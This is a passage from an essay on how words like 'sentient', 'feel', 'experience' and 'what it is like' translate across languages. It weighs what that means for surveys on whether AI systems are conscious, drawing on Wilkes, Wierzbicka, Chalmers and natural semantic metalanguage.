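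So the terms mainly mark a being as part of the cycle of rebirth, and the capacity to feel is the usual sign that it belongs. A discourse in the Pali scriptures supports this reading with a pun. When the Buddha is asked what makes something a *satta*, the Pali form of *sattva*, he answers with a word that sounds the same and means "stuck", so a being is whoever is stuck in craving. Other Indian traditions drew the boundary of sentience differently. Guillaume writes that Hindus, Buddhists, Sikhs and Jains use "sentient being" for most animals, but Jains also attribute life and a sense of touch to plants.

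If a Chinese survey asked whether an AI could be a *zhongsheng*, the question would translate back into English as "Could an AI be a sentient being?" and seem correct. But a Buddhist respondent might say no because a program has no past lives, and still think that it suffers. Another might say yes because a mind could be reborn in a machine. The Dalai Lama has said that he could not rule out a stream of consciousness entering a computer if the physical and karmic conditions were right. On that view, engineers could at most build a suitable body, and whether a being was reborn in it would depend on that being's previous life.

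*Youqing* would be no safer as a translation. Most people in Beijing know the word from the saying that *youqing* people, meaning lovers, should end up married. Because so many users are now attached to chatbot companions, some respondents would think they were being asked whether the machine loves them back.

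## Feeling, experience and "what it is like"

Survey researchers who doubt that people will understand "conscious" or "sentient" can add a definition in plainer words. These are usually "feel", "experience" or "what it is like", all of which are hard to translate.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad drops the word "consciousness" and uses "feeling" instead. In *Diverging on Terms, Converging on Substance (Reply to Galen Strawson)*, he doubts that a robot could do everything people do without really feeling, though he admits he cannot explain why it would need to feel. English readers will follow this easily, but Italian speakers would normally take *Il robot sente?*, the literal translation of "Does the robot feel?", to mean "Can the robot hear?"

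### A pain, a mood and some sand

The table translates "feel" in a sentence about pain, one about sadness and one about touch.

| Language | Pain | Sadness | Touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | I feel a pain in my knee | I feel sad | I feel the sand under my feet |
| German | Ich spüre einen Schmerz im Knie | Ich fühle mich traurig | Ich spüre den Sand unter den Füßen |
| Italian | Sento un dolore al ginocchio | Mi sento triste | Sento la sabbia sotto i piedi |
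| Japanese | Hiza ni itami o kanjiru | Kanashimi o kanjiru | Ashi no ura ni suna o kanjiru |

In German, *fühlen* can also be used for the knee and the sand, but *spüren* is better for something one notices in the body. A third verb, *empfinden*, is more formal and works for pain and grief. Each verb has uses that could apply to a machine that feels nothing. German companies can *spüren* higher energy prices, much as companies in English can "feel the pinch". To *empfinden* a remark as unfair is to consider it unfair, and chatbots routinely make such judgements.

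Italian *sentire* fits all three sentences, but it can also mean "hear" or "smell". The reflexive form in *mi sento triste* excludes those meanings, so a pollster could safely ask whether a machine can *sentirsi triste* ("feel sad"). For emotions and pain in general, *provare* is the better verb. It also means "to try", but nobody will read *prova dolore* ("feels pain") that way.

The Japanese sentences are grammatical but a little stiff. Someone with a sore knee would normally say *hiza ga itai*, "my knee hurts", and a sad person would say *kanashii*. Speakers use these adjectives in plain statements mainly about themselves. When they talk about somebody else, they add an ending that means "seems" or "shows signs of", because they can't feel another person's sadness. A translator who used the everyday adjectives for a chatbot might end up asking whether it seems sad, and many chatbots can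 seem sad. *Kanjiru* avoids this problem. The Japanese edition of Victoria Braithwaite's book *Do Fish Feel Pain?* uses it in the title, and the same question about AI would sound just as natural.

The linguists Cliff Goddard and Anna Wierzbicka have analysed touch words such as "rough" and "smooth", and NSM Approach's *Browsing results for WIERZBICKA ANNA* summarises their analysis. On their account, somebody touches a thing with part of the body, feels something in that part (an idea they think every language can express), and so comes to know something about the thing. A robot with pressure sensors in its feet could touch sand and learn that it is rough, but whether it would also feel anything is disputed. The table's sentence about sand doesn't separate feeling from touching and learning in any of the four languages.

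### "Experience" in English

"Experience" seems safer than "feel" because it covers seeing and hearing as well as pain. Philosophers of mind like it for that reason, and some say it is the ordinary English word for phenomenal consciousness.

Wierzbicka (2010), in *Experience, evidence, and sense*, argues that the word "experience" is peculiarly English. She traces all three words in her title to British empiricism, the tradition of Locke and Hume, and thinks they shape how English speakers see the world without their noticing. In an earlier article, which NSM Approach also summarises, she says that translators often cannot put "experience" even into other European languages without distorting it.

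Wierzbicka distinguishes an older group of meanings of "experience", to do with accumulated knowledge, from a modern group, in which an experience is an episode with some aspects known only to the person it happens to. Sytsma and Fischer (2023), in *‘Experience’, ordinary and philosophical*, object that her examples do not support so much emphasis on awareness. When somebody calls a water birth "a great experience", the experience is the birth, which other people attended, and "great" describes the speaker's reaction. I think they are right about the birth, though Wierzbicka could reply that speakers would hardly call it an experience if it had affected nobody.

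Sytsma and Fischer also took random samples of about 100 uses each of "experience" and "experiences" from three kinds of American and academic writing, and sorted them by meaning. The table shows the share of uses that referred to something in the mind rather than to knowledge, skill or an event.

| Where the word occurred | "experience" | "experiences" |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academic English | 3% | 2% |
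| General academic writing | 13% | 5% |
| Philosophy journals | 35% | 75% |

Only five of the non-academic uses had the mental meaning, and even those came from sources such as an interview with a professor and a discussion of a philosopher's work on near-death experiences. The philosophers' sense is therefore rare in ordinary English, though people may still understand it easily. "Subjective experience" also points readers towards the mind more clearly than "experience" alone.

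Sytsma and Fischer describe a study by Sytsma and Ozdemir in which people without philosophical training tended to agree that a simple robot "experienced red" but to deny that it "experienced pain". Philosophers in an earlier version, which used "saw red" and "felt pain", tended to deny both. So an English speaker who agrees that a machine with a camera has visual experiences may mean only that the camera works.

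### "Experience" in other languages

Publishers Weekly, the American book trade magazine, points out that Germans use *erfahren* for learning from life and *erleben* for living through something, while English speakers use "experience" for both. Other languages make similar but not identical distinctions.

| Language | Twenty years of teaching | A balloon trip | The taste of coffee, as philosophers discuss it |
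|---|---|---|---|
| English | experience | experience | experience |
| German | Erfahrung | Erlebnis | Erleben, Erlebnis |
| Russian | opyt | no close match | opyt, perezhivanie |
| Japanese | keiken | taiken, keiken | taiken, keiken |
| Chinese | jingyan | tiyan, jingli | tiyan, jingyan |

The German noun *Erlebnis* usually means a memorable experience. An *Erlebnisbad*, for example, is a swimming pool with slides and a wave machine. "Does AI have *Erlebnisse*?" therefore sounds like a question about memorable events, such as outings. The verbal noun *Erleben* suggests this less strongly, and German psychologists use it for experience in general.

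Russian *opyt* means accumulated experience or an experiment. A contributor to *Translating Experience* (2008), an online discussion, described it as experience "in the Hillary Clinton sense", the kind that presidential candidates claim to have. Russian philosophers still write about *sub"ektivnyi opyt*, "subjective experience". *Perezhivanie* is closer to feeling, but it tends to suggest strong emotion, and the verb *perezhivat'* often means "to worry". A Russian asked whether a chatbot has *perezhivaniya* may well think the question is about whether it worries.

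Japanese *keiken* and Chinese *jingyan* are the same compound (経験, 经验), and so are *taiken* and *tiyan* (体験, 体验). The first pair tends to mean what people have learned, and the second what they go through themselves. *Jingyan* is risky in a question about AI because Chinese engineers use it for the stored records of past attempts that some systems learn from, and gamers use it for the points their characters collect. *Tiyan* is better, but it is also the word in "user experience", so a careless phrase like *AI tiyan* could refer to what it is like to use the product. *Taiken* has a similar commercial use in Japan, where companies offer a free *taiken*, or trial session.

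As Sytsma and Fischer note, French *expérience* can still mean "experiment", which English "experience" stopped meaning after the eighteenth century. *L'IA fait-elle des expériences ?* would most naturally mean "Does AI carry out experiments?", to which the answer is yes.

### The bat in translation

Philosophers often try to avoid these difficulties with a phrase made famous by Nagel (1974) in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*. Nagel proposed that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. A bat finds its way by echoes, and however much we learn about its brain, we may still not know what that is like for the bat. The phrase uses short, common words, but translators of the title have had to make quite different choices.

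| Language | Title | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| German | Wie ist es, eine Fledermaus zu sein? | How is it to be a bat? |
| French | Quel effet cela fait-il d'être une chauve-souris ? | What effect does it make to be a bat? |
| Spanish | ¿Qué se siente ser un murciélago? | What does one feel being a bat? |
| Japanese | Kōmori de aru to wa dono yō na koto ka | What sort of thing is it to be a bat? |
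| Portuguese | Como é ser um morcego? | How is it to be a bat? |

Among these translations of Nagel's title "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", only the Spanish contains a word for feeling, and only the French contains "effect". The French wording is the one Waymel uses in an article on Nagel, and a 1983 French translation has almost the same words. The Brazilian title, *Como é ser um Morcego?*, contains neither word, and neither do the German and Japanese titles.

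The Spanish version makes the topic clear at once, but *se siente* suits some conscious states better than others, since people don't normally say that they feel a colour or a thought. McGinn makes a related complaint about the English phrase in *On What It's Like*, where he says that it applies only to roughly the sensations, such as pains, tastes and colours, and that we would be better off without it. If he is right, the Spanish translation loses less than it seems to. The Japanese title makes the topic less clear. A reader could fairly answer it with "It is to be a mammal that sleeps upside down", and would need the essay to see why that wouldn't satisfy Nagel.

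The question "what is it like?" is easier to translate than the statement "there is something it is like". A survey definition needs the statement, because respondents have to judge whether there is anything it is like to be the machine. The usual German version is *es ist irgendwie, dieser Organismus zu sein*, literally "it is somehow to be this organism". Germans also say *irgendwie* when they can't be more precise, so the sentence can sound unfinished.

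### An ordinary phrase or a technical term?

Translators would handle "what it is like" differently depending on whether it is ordinary English or philosophers' jargon. The philosopher David Lewis thought that the phrase was ordinary enough but had a special technical sense in discussions of consciousness. That would explain why philosophers who say that there is nothing it is like to be a zombie do not mean that nothing resembles a zombie, since their zombies behave exactly like people.

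Farrell (2016), in *‘What it is Like’ Talk is not Technical Talk*, agrees that the phrase is not about resemblance but denies that philosophers invented this use. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1926 that we know "what it is like to see a star", with no sign that he was introducing a new term. Nagel did announce a new term in his essay, "subjective character", but he explained it using "what it is like". Farrell also found the phrase outside philosophy. An 1891 magazine mentions someone who does not know what it is like to be scorched by lightning, and in a 1912 English version of Chekhov's *The Seagull*, Nina asks the writer Trigorin, "What is it like to be famous?"

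Chekhov's line is also a translation. The Russian is *Kak chuvstvuetsya izvestnost'?*, literally "How is fame felt?" The translator replaced a verb of feeling with "what is it like", the reverse of the change in the Spanish translation of Nagel. Trigorin answers that fame is probably felt *nikak*, "in no way". This is close to saying that there is nothing it is like to be famous, which suggests that Russians can express the idea without a special phrase.

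Stoljar (2016), in *The Semantics of 'What it's like' and the Nature of Consciousness*, also treats "what it is like" as an ordinary phrase and holds that context decides whether it concerns experience. Farrell reports him as saying that people outside philosophy have understood and used the phrase since the mid-1960s. Farrell accepts this but finds it inconclusive, because a technical term from Russell's generation could have spread to the public by then. Stoljar also argues that if the phrase were technical, philosophers' notion of consciousness would be too, and so would be of little interest. Farrell replies that a technical term can stand for an ordinary notion, as "epistaxis" does for a nosebleed.

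Gottlieb (2020), in *Replies to Commentators*, sides with Farrell but admits that undergraduates can find it hard to grasp exactly what the phrase "what it is like" means. He reasonably says that this doesn't make the phrase technical, since much of philosophy is difficult. The difficulty should still concern pollsters, because survey respondents have no tutor to explain the phrase to them.

Farrell makes a good case for questions like Nina's. But all his examples from outside philosophy ask or describe what something is like for a person. None has the form "there is something it is like to be X", which leaves open whether X has any experiences. An English speaker who understands "What is it like to be famous?" may still be puzzled by "There is something it is like to be this software."

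If "what it is like" is an ordinary phrase, a translator should use whatever people say when they ask a celebrity about fame. In Spanish that is *¿Qué se siente ser famoso?*, and French and German speakers use the same patterns as their translations of Nagel's title. Japanese speakers would ask *donna kanji?*, roughly "what sort of feeling?" (*kanji* here comes from *kanjiru* and is unrelated to the word for written characters). The published Japanese title would then be the wrong model for a survey, although it suits a philosophy book. If the phrase is technical, the everyday equivalents could mislead, and the translator should use the local philosophers' established term and explain it. A survey of the public would probably do better to leave the term out.

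### Translating one definition

Dreksler and colleagues used all of these words in the definition they gave respondents, which contains "experience" or "experiences" seven times in two sentences. The definition also appeared whenever respondents moved the cursor over "subjective experience", so they would keep encountering a poor translation throughout the survey.

The table gives one possible translation into German and one into Japanese. Neither has been tried on respondents.

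| English | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| "subjective experience" | subjektives Erleben | shukanteki taiken |
| "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view" | die Fähigkeit, die Welt aus einer einzigen Perspektive zu erleben | hitotsu no shiten kara sekai o taiken suru nōryoku |
| perceiving, including "visual or auditory experiences" | Wahrnehmen, z. B. visuelles oder auditives Erleben | chikaku, tatoeba shikaku ya chōkaku no taiken |
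| feeling, including "the experience of pleasure and pain" | Empfinden, z. B. das Erleben von Lust und Schmerz | kanjiru koto, tatoeba kairaku ya itami no taiken |
| "an internal experience from its own perspective" | ein inneres Erleben aus der eigenen Perspektive | sore jishin no shiten kara no naiteki na taiken |
| "there is something it is like to be that AI system" | es fühlt sich irgendwie an, dieses KI-System zu sein | sono AI shisutemu de aru koto ni wa nanraka no kanji ga tomonau |

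The choice of noun for "experience" affects every row. *Erfahrung* and *keiken* can also mean accumulated knowledge, so a respondent could say yes because the system has learned from a great deal of text. *Erleben* and *taiken* avoid this but sound somewhat less natural. The table uses the clumsier *auditives Erleben* because *Hörerlebnis*, the obvious German compound for an auditory experience, is a word from headphone advertisements.

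"Point of view" can also mean an opinion, and so can German *Standpunkt*. *Perspektive* is safer, but *aus einer einzigen Perspektive* may suggest that the machine is one-sided. Dropping *einzigen* ("single") would avoid that but lose part of the English definition.

For "feeling", German *Empfinden* suits pain better than *Fühlen*, which could lead readers to think mainly of emotions. "Pleasure" has no equivalent that fits well in German or Japanese. Philosophers writing in German usually pair *Schmerz* (pain) with *Lust*, but *Lust* also means desire, often sexual. *Freude* avoids that association but means joy, which is narrower than pleasure. In Japanese, *kairaku* has a hint of self-indulgence, and *yorokobi* also means joy.

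In English, the "its" in "its own perspective" can refer to an animal or an object. The usual Japanese word for "own" is *jibun*, which speakers normally use for people and animals. Translating the phrase as *jibun no shiten* would treat the machine as somebody with a point of view, but the respondent is supposed to decide whether it is. *Sore jishin*, "that thing itself", is more neutral, though it slightly suggests that the machine is only a thing.

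Both translations of the last row bring in feeling. The English questionnaire partly supports this, because an earlier question by Dreksler and colleagues described subjective experience as having experiences that "feel like something from a single point of view". The literal alternatives, "it is somehow to be that AI system" and its Japanese counterpart, would baffle many readers. But the researchers also warn that people may be more sceptical about AI when a definition emphasises states such as pleasure and pain. An extra word for feeling could therefore lower the figures a little, even if people in Germany, Japan and the United States agreed about the machines.

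The clause in the last row matters most because it should exclude an ordinary camera. The English definition seems to have done this reasonably well. If most respondents had thought a camera was enough, they would hardly have considered it so unlikely that a system meeting the definition already existed. German and Japanese readers would need an equally clear last clause, but that clause translates worst.

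Some of the AI researchers Dreksler and colleagues surveyed may have had to translate "experience" for themselves. The researchers had published at international conferences, and the payment arrangements mention respondents from China and Israel. They probably read the questionnaire in English, so Chinese speakers among them may have had to choose between *tiyan* and *jingyan*, and nobody recorded which they chose.

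## Does a missing word show a missing concept?

Many translators have trouble with "consciousness", "sentience" and "experience", so a sceptic may wonder whether English speakers invented the concepts. The philosopher Wilkes uses this trouble as part of her case against the concept of consciousness. Wierzbicka thinks it shows that philosophers should change their vocabulary. In a commentary on the philosopher David Chalmers, Irvine cites the work of both as examples of linguistic methods that deserve more use.

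### Greek, Chinese and a dash

Wilkes's chapter appeared in English in 1988 as "——, yìshì, duh, um, and consciousness". The dash stands for classical Greek, which she thinks has no words for "mind" or "consciousness", and *duh* and *um* are the two Croatian candidates for "mind".

1. People who want consciousness at the centre of psychology say that it is obvious. We all know that we are conscious.
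2. If something about people is obvious to everyone, ordinary speakers will usually have a word for it.
3. Classical Greek, Chinese and English before the seventeenth century have no general equivalent of "conscious".
4. Speakers of these languages nevertheless described human psychology very well.
5. So consciousness is probably not obvious in the way its defenders suppose, and they owe us another reason to think that psychology needs it.

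Wilkes explains the second step with tigers and electrons. We would be surprised if people who lived among tigers had no word for them, but we don't expect the ancient Greeks to have had a word for electrons. Defenders of consciousness talk about it as if it were as familiar to everyone as tigers are to people who live among them.

For the fourth step she relies on Greek drama, such as Euripides' portrait of Medea, and on Aristotle, who wrote about sleep, waking, dreams, pain, emotion, the five senses and reasoning, but not about a private inner stage on which experiences appear. He says that we perceive that we perceive, but also that we perceive that we are walking, so the remark is not specifically about inner experience. The Greek *psyche*, usually translated as "soul", is not equivalent to "mind", because every living thing has one, including plants.

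Wilkes says that none of this proves anything. Every language lacks words that others have, and scientists need terms that ordinary speakers didn't already have, such as "gene" and "tectonic plate". She grants that "consciousness" might be such a term. She uses the facts about languages only to make readers ask the question.

### Obvious things without names

The second premise is too strong. English speakers know what the back of the knee is, though they have no everyday word for it as Germans do (*Kniekehle*). Wilkes could answer that the back of the knee doesn't matter much, since she says that a missing word is interesting only when it concerns something central to a science. But people can also notice important things one at a time without a general noun for them. They saw things fall long before Newton treated falling apples and the moon's orbit as cases of gravity. Aristotle could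 likewise discuss pains and dreams without a noun that covers both.

This reply doesn't answer all of Wilkes's argument. Even if the examples of consciousness are obvious, the category may not be. Anyone who calls consciousness *in general* obvious still has to explain why so many clever people did without the word.

Her third premise depends on what counts as a general equivalent. English "run" applies to athletes, noses, rivers and companies. Probably no other language has one verb for all four, but nobody concludes from this that the concept of running is obscure. Wilkes accepts that Greek and Chinese words translate "conscious" perfectly well in some contexts. Chinese has partial equivalents in the three uses of *yishi* that Qiu distinguished, rather than lacking a word. Middle English had *inwit*, which partly overlapped with "consciousness". Greek is the most convincing of the three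 examples, but about six centuries after Aristotle, Plotinus more or less filled the gap with the Greek word *synaisthesis*, which was apparently Cudworth's model for the English noun.

Borrowing is also evidence against a close tie between words and concepts. Nishi Amane was using *ishiki* to translate Western philosophy within five years of the start of the Meiji era, and French readers took about half a century to accept Coste's new sense of *conscience* without its hyphen. German and Japanese speakers borrowed "stress" from English in the twentieth century, though people in Japan had presumably been overworked before they had the word *sutoresu*. Quick borrowing suggests that speakers already had a concept close to the new word's meaning, but it doesn't prove this, because people can learn a theory along with a word. Someone who learns to call a bad month "stress" may also learn to regard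 it as a cause of illness.

It is easy to slide from the word to the concept and from the concept to the thing itself. The table keeps them apart. (Phlogiston was a substance that chemists once thought burning objects gave off.)

| Case | Established word? | Concept? | The thing itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The back of the knee, for English speakers | No everyday one | Yes | Yes |
| Oxygen, for Aristotle | No | No | Yes |
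| Phlogiston, for a chemist in 1750 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pain, for Aristotle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consciousness in general, for Aristotle | No | Disputed | Yes, unless nobody has it |

Wilkes's evidence is about the first column. Showing that people lacked the concept requires more evidence, such as a sign that they could not draw a distinction even when it would have helped them. Showing that the thing does not exist requires a different kind of evidence.

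### Croatian minds and natural kinds

In Croatian the difficulty is the other way round. *Svijest* does well enough for "consciousness", but nothing quite fits "mind". A professional psychologist assured Wilkes that *um* was an exact translation. Two philosophers found *um* too intellectual and preferred *duh*, though they admitted that it was not exact either, and it has a flavour of "spirit". A medium-sized dictionary offered at least ten Croatian words for "mind". (She suspected that the psychologist thought she was criticising the Croatian language and was defending it.)

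Croatian psychologists manage without agreeing on a word for "mind". Many of the people Wilkes asked said that psychologists study *ličnost*, roughly "personality". She concludes that psychology doesn't need the concept of mind, and proposes to treat consciousness the same way. But if the lack of a good word for "mind" counts against the mind, then the existence of a Croatian word for "consciousness", *svijest*, ought to count in favour of consciousness. She can avoid this conclusion only by giving such evidence very little weight, as her own caveat recommends.

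Wilkes's main argument against consciousness as a scientific term is about natural kinds and doesn't depend on comparing languages. Natural kinds are groupings that exist in nature and about which scientists can discover laws. Gold and tigers are natural kinds, but briefcases and fences are not. Some kinds, such as metals and fish, are loose, because most of the laws apply only to subgroups. Wilkes thinks consciousness is not even a loose kind. "Conscious" covers being awake, bodily sensations such as pains and itches, perception by the senses, and thoughts such as beliefs and wishes. Each group has borderline cases. For example, an experienced driver can talk throughout a journey, brake for a lorry and remember nothing of it afterwards. At a conference in Bielefeld, psychologists split about evenly over whether such a driver had been conscious of the road.

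Wilkes doubts that a term covering both pains and thoughts about mathematics names a natural kind. She would let psychologists study the four groups separately. She remarks that psychologists a century earlier had worried in much the same way about "the will", which few people now think of as a natural kind.

The obvious reply, which is Nagel's, is that having toothache and seeing red do have something in common, because there is something it is like to do each. Wilkes distrusts this reply because she doubts that seeing gives us "visual experiences" in the plural, as a bad tooth gives us pains. A pain can throb or last five minutes, and we seldom describe seeing in such terms. Dictionaries can't settle this disagreement, even if they show that speakers elsewhere group some of the same things together, as Indonesians do when they use *sadar* for both "awake" and "aware". A widespread grouping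 can still be a poor guide to nature, as it was when many peoples counted whales as fish.

### Wierzbicka's objection to English

In *From ‘Consciousness’ to ‘I Think, I Feel, I Know’*, Wierzbicka (2019) criticises Chalmers for discussing what goes on in people's heads without paying attention to the words.

1. Philosophers of consciousness want to say something valid about all human beings.
2. To do so, they must think from a "panhuman" point of view, in words that people everywhere could use.
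3. "Consciousness" and "experience" are untranslatable English words that one particular history and culture produced.
4. So philosophers should say what they mean with words that do translate, such as THINK, KNOW and FEEL.

The second step goes back at least to *On folk conceptions of mind* (Wierzbicka, 2006), which argues that comparing different peoples' ideas requires a neutral language, and that English isn't neutral because it is full of its own folk ideas. Wierzbicka's alternative is natural semantic metalanguage, a small set of words said to exist in every language. *“Experience” in John Searle’s account of the mind*, which she published the same year, uses the philosopher as an example.

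Wierzbicka does not share Wilkes's doubts about whether there is anything for the word to describe. Kotuła (2026), in *Założenia teoretyczne w intuicjach problemu świadomości* ("Theoretical assumptions in intuitions about the problem of consciousness"), lists her among the opponents of illusionism, the view that consciousness is a kind of introspective illusion. Wierzbicka apparently thinks illusionism is too obviously false to be worth anyone's time. She considers it beyond dispute that people feel things, and her complaint is about the English nouns.

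Wierzbicka (2016) distinguishes universal words, which have precise counterparts in all or nearly all languages, from culture-specific words, which have none outside the culture that shaped them. "Experience" is a fairly good example of a culture-specific word, since even German speakers have to choose between *Erfahrung* and *Erlebnis*. "Consciousness" is a weaker example. Wilkes regards the French and German words as true equivalents and dates them to about the same period as the English one. If "consciousness" is specific to a culture, that culture includes much of Europe and, by now, arguably Japan. Many of the words that matter in a survey about machines have partial equivalents, so they fall between Wierzbicka's two classes.

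The second step fails when we apply it to other sciences. Botanists coined "photosynthesis" from Greek parts in the 1890s, and what they say about it is true even of rice grown where farmers have never had a word for it. People everywhere have a pancreas, whether or not their language has a word for it. A statement can be true of people who cannot express it, so a philosopher who claims that all humans are conscious need not be wrong merely because the claim is hard to translate into Thai.

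Wierzbicka's argument is stronger when it concerns what people *think*. If a researcher reports that villagers in northern Thailand do not believe machines are conscious, the villagers should be able to recognise that belief as their own. If they had said only that machines have no *winyan*, or soul, the researcher would have replaced their opinion with a different one in translation.

### Chalmers on pain

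In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) asks why people think there is a "hard problem" of explaining why physical processes in the brain come with any experience at all. His working assumption is that this puzzlement is widespread and comes partly from ways of looking into our own minds that most humans share. Culture and language also affect what people say about the mind, and he allows that they may sometimes overwhelm this shared influence.

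Many readers doubted the assumption. About a quarter of the published commentaries discussed whether such intuitions are universal or local, according to Chalmers, as quoted by Closer To Truth. He replied in *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?* (2020). According to Kotuła, he argued that people can be puzzled without a general concept of phenomenal consciousness, because a particular concept such as pain is enough. In 2018 Chalmers had already said that many or most people have concepts of feeling pain and experiencing colour, while remaining neutral on whether they also have a concept that unites these. Somebody with no word for consciousness can still wonder how signals in a nerve could amount to a pain, or whether another person's green might look like their own red.

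This is a good answer to anyone who infers a missing idea from a missing noun, though it shows only that people without the noun *could* find the mind puzzling, not that they do. *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* presents four studies in which the intuition that experience cannot be reduced to physical processes was not widespread. In *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) argue, partly from a cross-cultural study, that the concept of phenomenal consciousness itself is not widespread. If they are right, many English speakers have the word "consciousness" but lack the philosophers' concept, so finding a matching word in a dictionary would be no better evidence of what concepts people have than finding none.

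Kotuła objects that "pain" has its own problems. People use it for something wrong in the body as well as for the feeling. And someone who says that pain can't be explained in purely physical terms may mean that such an explanation would belittle human suffering, a moral objection that has little to do with how pain feels. For Kotuła, the philosophers' intuition counts only if the speaker has nothing but the felt quality in mind. Few remarks in ordinary conversation would pass that test. But pollsters should take the warning seriously, because a respondent who denies that a chatbot can be in pain may be thinking only that it has no body to injure.

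### Replacing the word

Some philosophers would drop the concept of consciousness. In *Consciousness: The Transmutation of a Concept* (1983), Patricia Churchland suggested that it might be abandoned, as phlogiston was. Her reasons came from neurology and psychology. One patient, whom brain damage had left blind in the left half of his visual field, could tell vertical from horizontal bars of light there almost every time, though he insisted he was guessing. Such cases show that people know less about their own minds than philosophers used to assume. This is a reason to revise the concept, and perhaps a weaker reason to abandon it.

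Philosophers returned to the idea, with AI in mind, at a workshop in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Berggruen Institute's *After 'Consciousness'* summarises the talks. Herman Cappelen, who led the workshop, argued that "consciousness" has no clear meaning, so we cannot answer questions about whether AI has it. He blames much of the problem on Nagel, who in his view misused the ordinary phrase "what it's like" in 1974. Farrell's examples from Russell and from an 1891 magazine cast doubt on that history.

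Keith Frankish, an illusionist, proposed two replacements. "Reactivity patterns" are the responses a stimulus produces across perception, movement, emotion and attention at a given moment. "Reactivity schemas" are simplified models the brain makes of those patterns to track things such as how good or bad its current state is. Frankish thinks that when we look inward, we mistake what the schemas represent for simple inner qualities, much as we see an arc of colours in the sky when sunlight passes through damp air. Under his proposal, researchers would ask how rich and well integrated a chatbot's reactivity patterns are, and whether it monitors them, instead of asking whether it is conscious. Governments could then protect systems in proportion to the answers.

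Engineers could work with these questions, and "reactivity" would be easy to translate, as technical terms with Latin roots often are. But the word would be little use in an opinion poll, since respondents would call a chatbot reactive because it answers when people type. Frankish also believes that people are mistaken about their inner qualities. Even if he is right, a pollster who wants to know how many people make the same mistake about machines has to ask in words that express the mistaken idea.

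Edouard Machery's replacement, "caring", is closer to everyday speech. Machery argues that ordinary people call something conscious mainly to mark it as deserving moral concern. He defines caring as the capacity to monitor what matters to one, approach or avoid it, and adjust to success and failure, and he thinks language models may have a very limited form of it. But the word translates badly. A hospital robot can care *for* patients without caring *about* them, and Japanese speakers use different expressions for the two. French *se soucier*, a standard translation of "care about", comes from the word for worry. In a survey, "Does the chatbot care?" would also invite people to judge how polite it is.

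Some people at the workshop who suspect an illusion don't want a new vocabulary. Amit Chaturvedi suggested that early Yogācāra Buddhists could keep the word "consciousness" as a practical tool for explaining suffering while denying that consciousness is ultimately real. Boris Babic, who thinks nobody can settle whether AI is conscious, warned that philosophers might repeat the old debates in new terms.

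### What pollsters need

A pollster can compare how many people in Britain and Germany believe in ghosts even if ghosts don't exist, as long as both groups understand the question in the same way. For that, the German translator only has to use *Gespenst* instead of the ambiguous *Geist*.

The same is true of conscious machines. Pollsters can compare answers across countries without deciding whether consciousness exists or is a natural kind, questions on which Wilkes and Frankish disagree with Chalmers. But they do need to consider Wilkes's observation that "conscious" covers several things that speakers of other languages may group differently, and Wierzbicka's point that people should be able to recognise the beliefs a researcher attributes to them. Together these are a good reason to ask separately about pain, pleasure and awareness of one's surroundings, and to include the general noun,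 if at all, as one item among several.

The weaker conclusion also means that a missing word for "sentient" doesn't justify leaving the question out of a survey in that language on the ground that the idea is foreign to respondents. People who lack the adjective can still have firm opinions about whether a machine could be in pain, and the survey team can ask them that in a phrase.

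## Describing minds with words found in every language

Natural semantic metalanguage (NSM) is a method of defining words using only simple words that its users believe every language has. If they are right, a pollster could ask about a machine's feelings without saying "conscious" or "sentient", and the question would mean the same in Thai as in French.

Three centuries ago, the philosopher Leibniz hoped to find an "alphabet of human thoughts", a set of ideas too simple to define, from which people build all their other ideas. Wierzbicka (2021) describes in *“Semantic Primitives”, fifty years later* how the Polish linguist Andrzej Bogusławski revived the project in 1963. She published a first list of 14 such ideas in 1972 and added to it as she, Goddard and others tested it on more languages. The list has had 65 ideas since 2014, and she and Goddard believe it is complete.

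### Sixty-five meanings and a small grammar

The list consists of semantic primes, meanings that nobody can explain in simpler words. Goddard (2002), in *The Search for the Shared Semantic Core of All Languages*, gives SAY as an example. Defining "X said something to Y" as "X did something because X wanted Y to know something" fails because it would also cover a host who, without speaking, yawns and looks at the clock to hint that the guests should leave. "Express verbally" also fails, because both words are harder than "say".

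The table shows about half of the primes. Most of the others concern time, place, quantity and size.

| Group | Primes |
|---|---|
| People and things | I, YOU, SOMEONE, SOMETHING, PEOPLE, BODY |
| Mental life | THINK, KNOW, WANT, DON'T WANT, FEEL, SEE, HEAR |
| Speech | SAY, WORDS, TRUE |
| Actions and events | DO, HAPPEN, MOVE, TOUCH |
| Evaluation | GOOD, BAD |
| Logic | NOT, MAYBE, CAN, BECAUSE, IF |

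Each prime fits only certain sentence patterns, and NSM researchers believe these patterns are universal too. Griffith University's *Metalanguage syntax* explains that something can HAPPEN, and that it can happen to a person or a thing. DO and SAY need a person as their subject. According to Griffith University's *Chart of NSM Semantic Primes* (2017), someone can FEEL something good or bad, feel it in part of the body, and feel it towards somebody or something else. But NSM does not allow "feel good *about* something", because not every language has that construction.

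The chart also rules out "and", "or", relative clauses and comparisons. An NSM writer therefore can't write "a machine that feels more than a dog", which contains a relative clause and a comparison. Writers may add a few complex words, called semantic molecules, if they have defined them in primes elsewhere. Most or all languages seem to have "water" and "child" as molecules. Only some have "money" and "paper", and the same would presumably be true of "computer".

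### Writing and testing an explication

A definition in NSM is called an explication. The German verb *gönnen*, to be glad of somebody else's good fortune, makes a convenient exercise. A first attempt at "A *gönnt* B something", written here as an illustration, might go like this:

1. something good happened to B
2. A knows it
3. A thinks about it like this: "this is good"
4. because of this, A feels something good

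To test an explication, the analyst substitutes it for the word and asks native speakers whether the sentence still means the same. This one works for a German who is pleased about a colleague's holiday. It works less well for a woman who says, with visible effort, that she *gönnt* her ex-husband his new happiness. She may well think it is good that he is happy, but she doesn't seem to feel anything good herself. So the analyst might delete the fourth line and try again with other sentences.

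In Goddard's published explication of "envious", someone feels something bad because they think that something good happened to another person and not to them, that this is bad, and that they want such things to happen to them. This fits envy of a neighbour who wins the lottery well, but it fits envy of another person's cheekbones less well, since it is a stretch to say that cheekbones are something that happened to a person. The example supports Goddard's claim that speakers can test explications, since anyone who knows English can look for such cases.

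### Looking for FEEL in a new language

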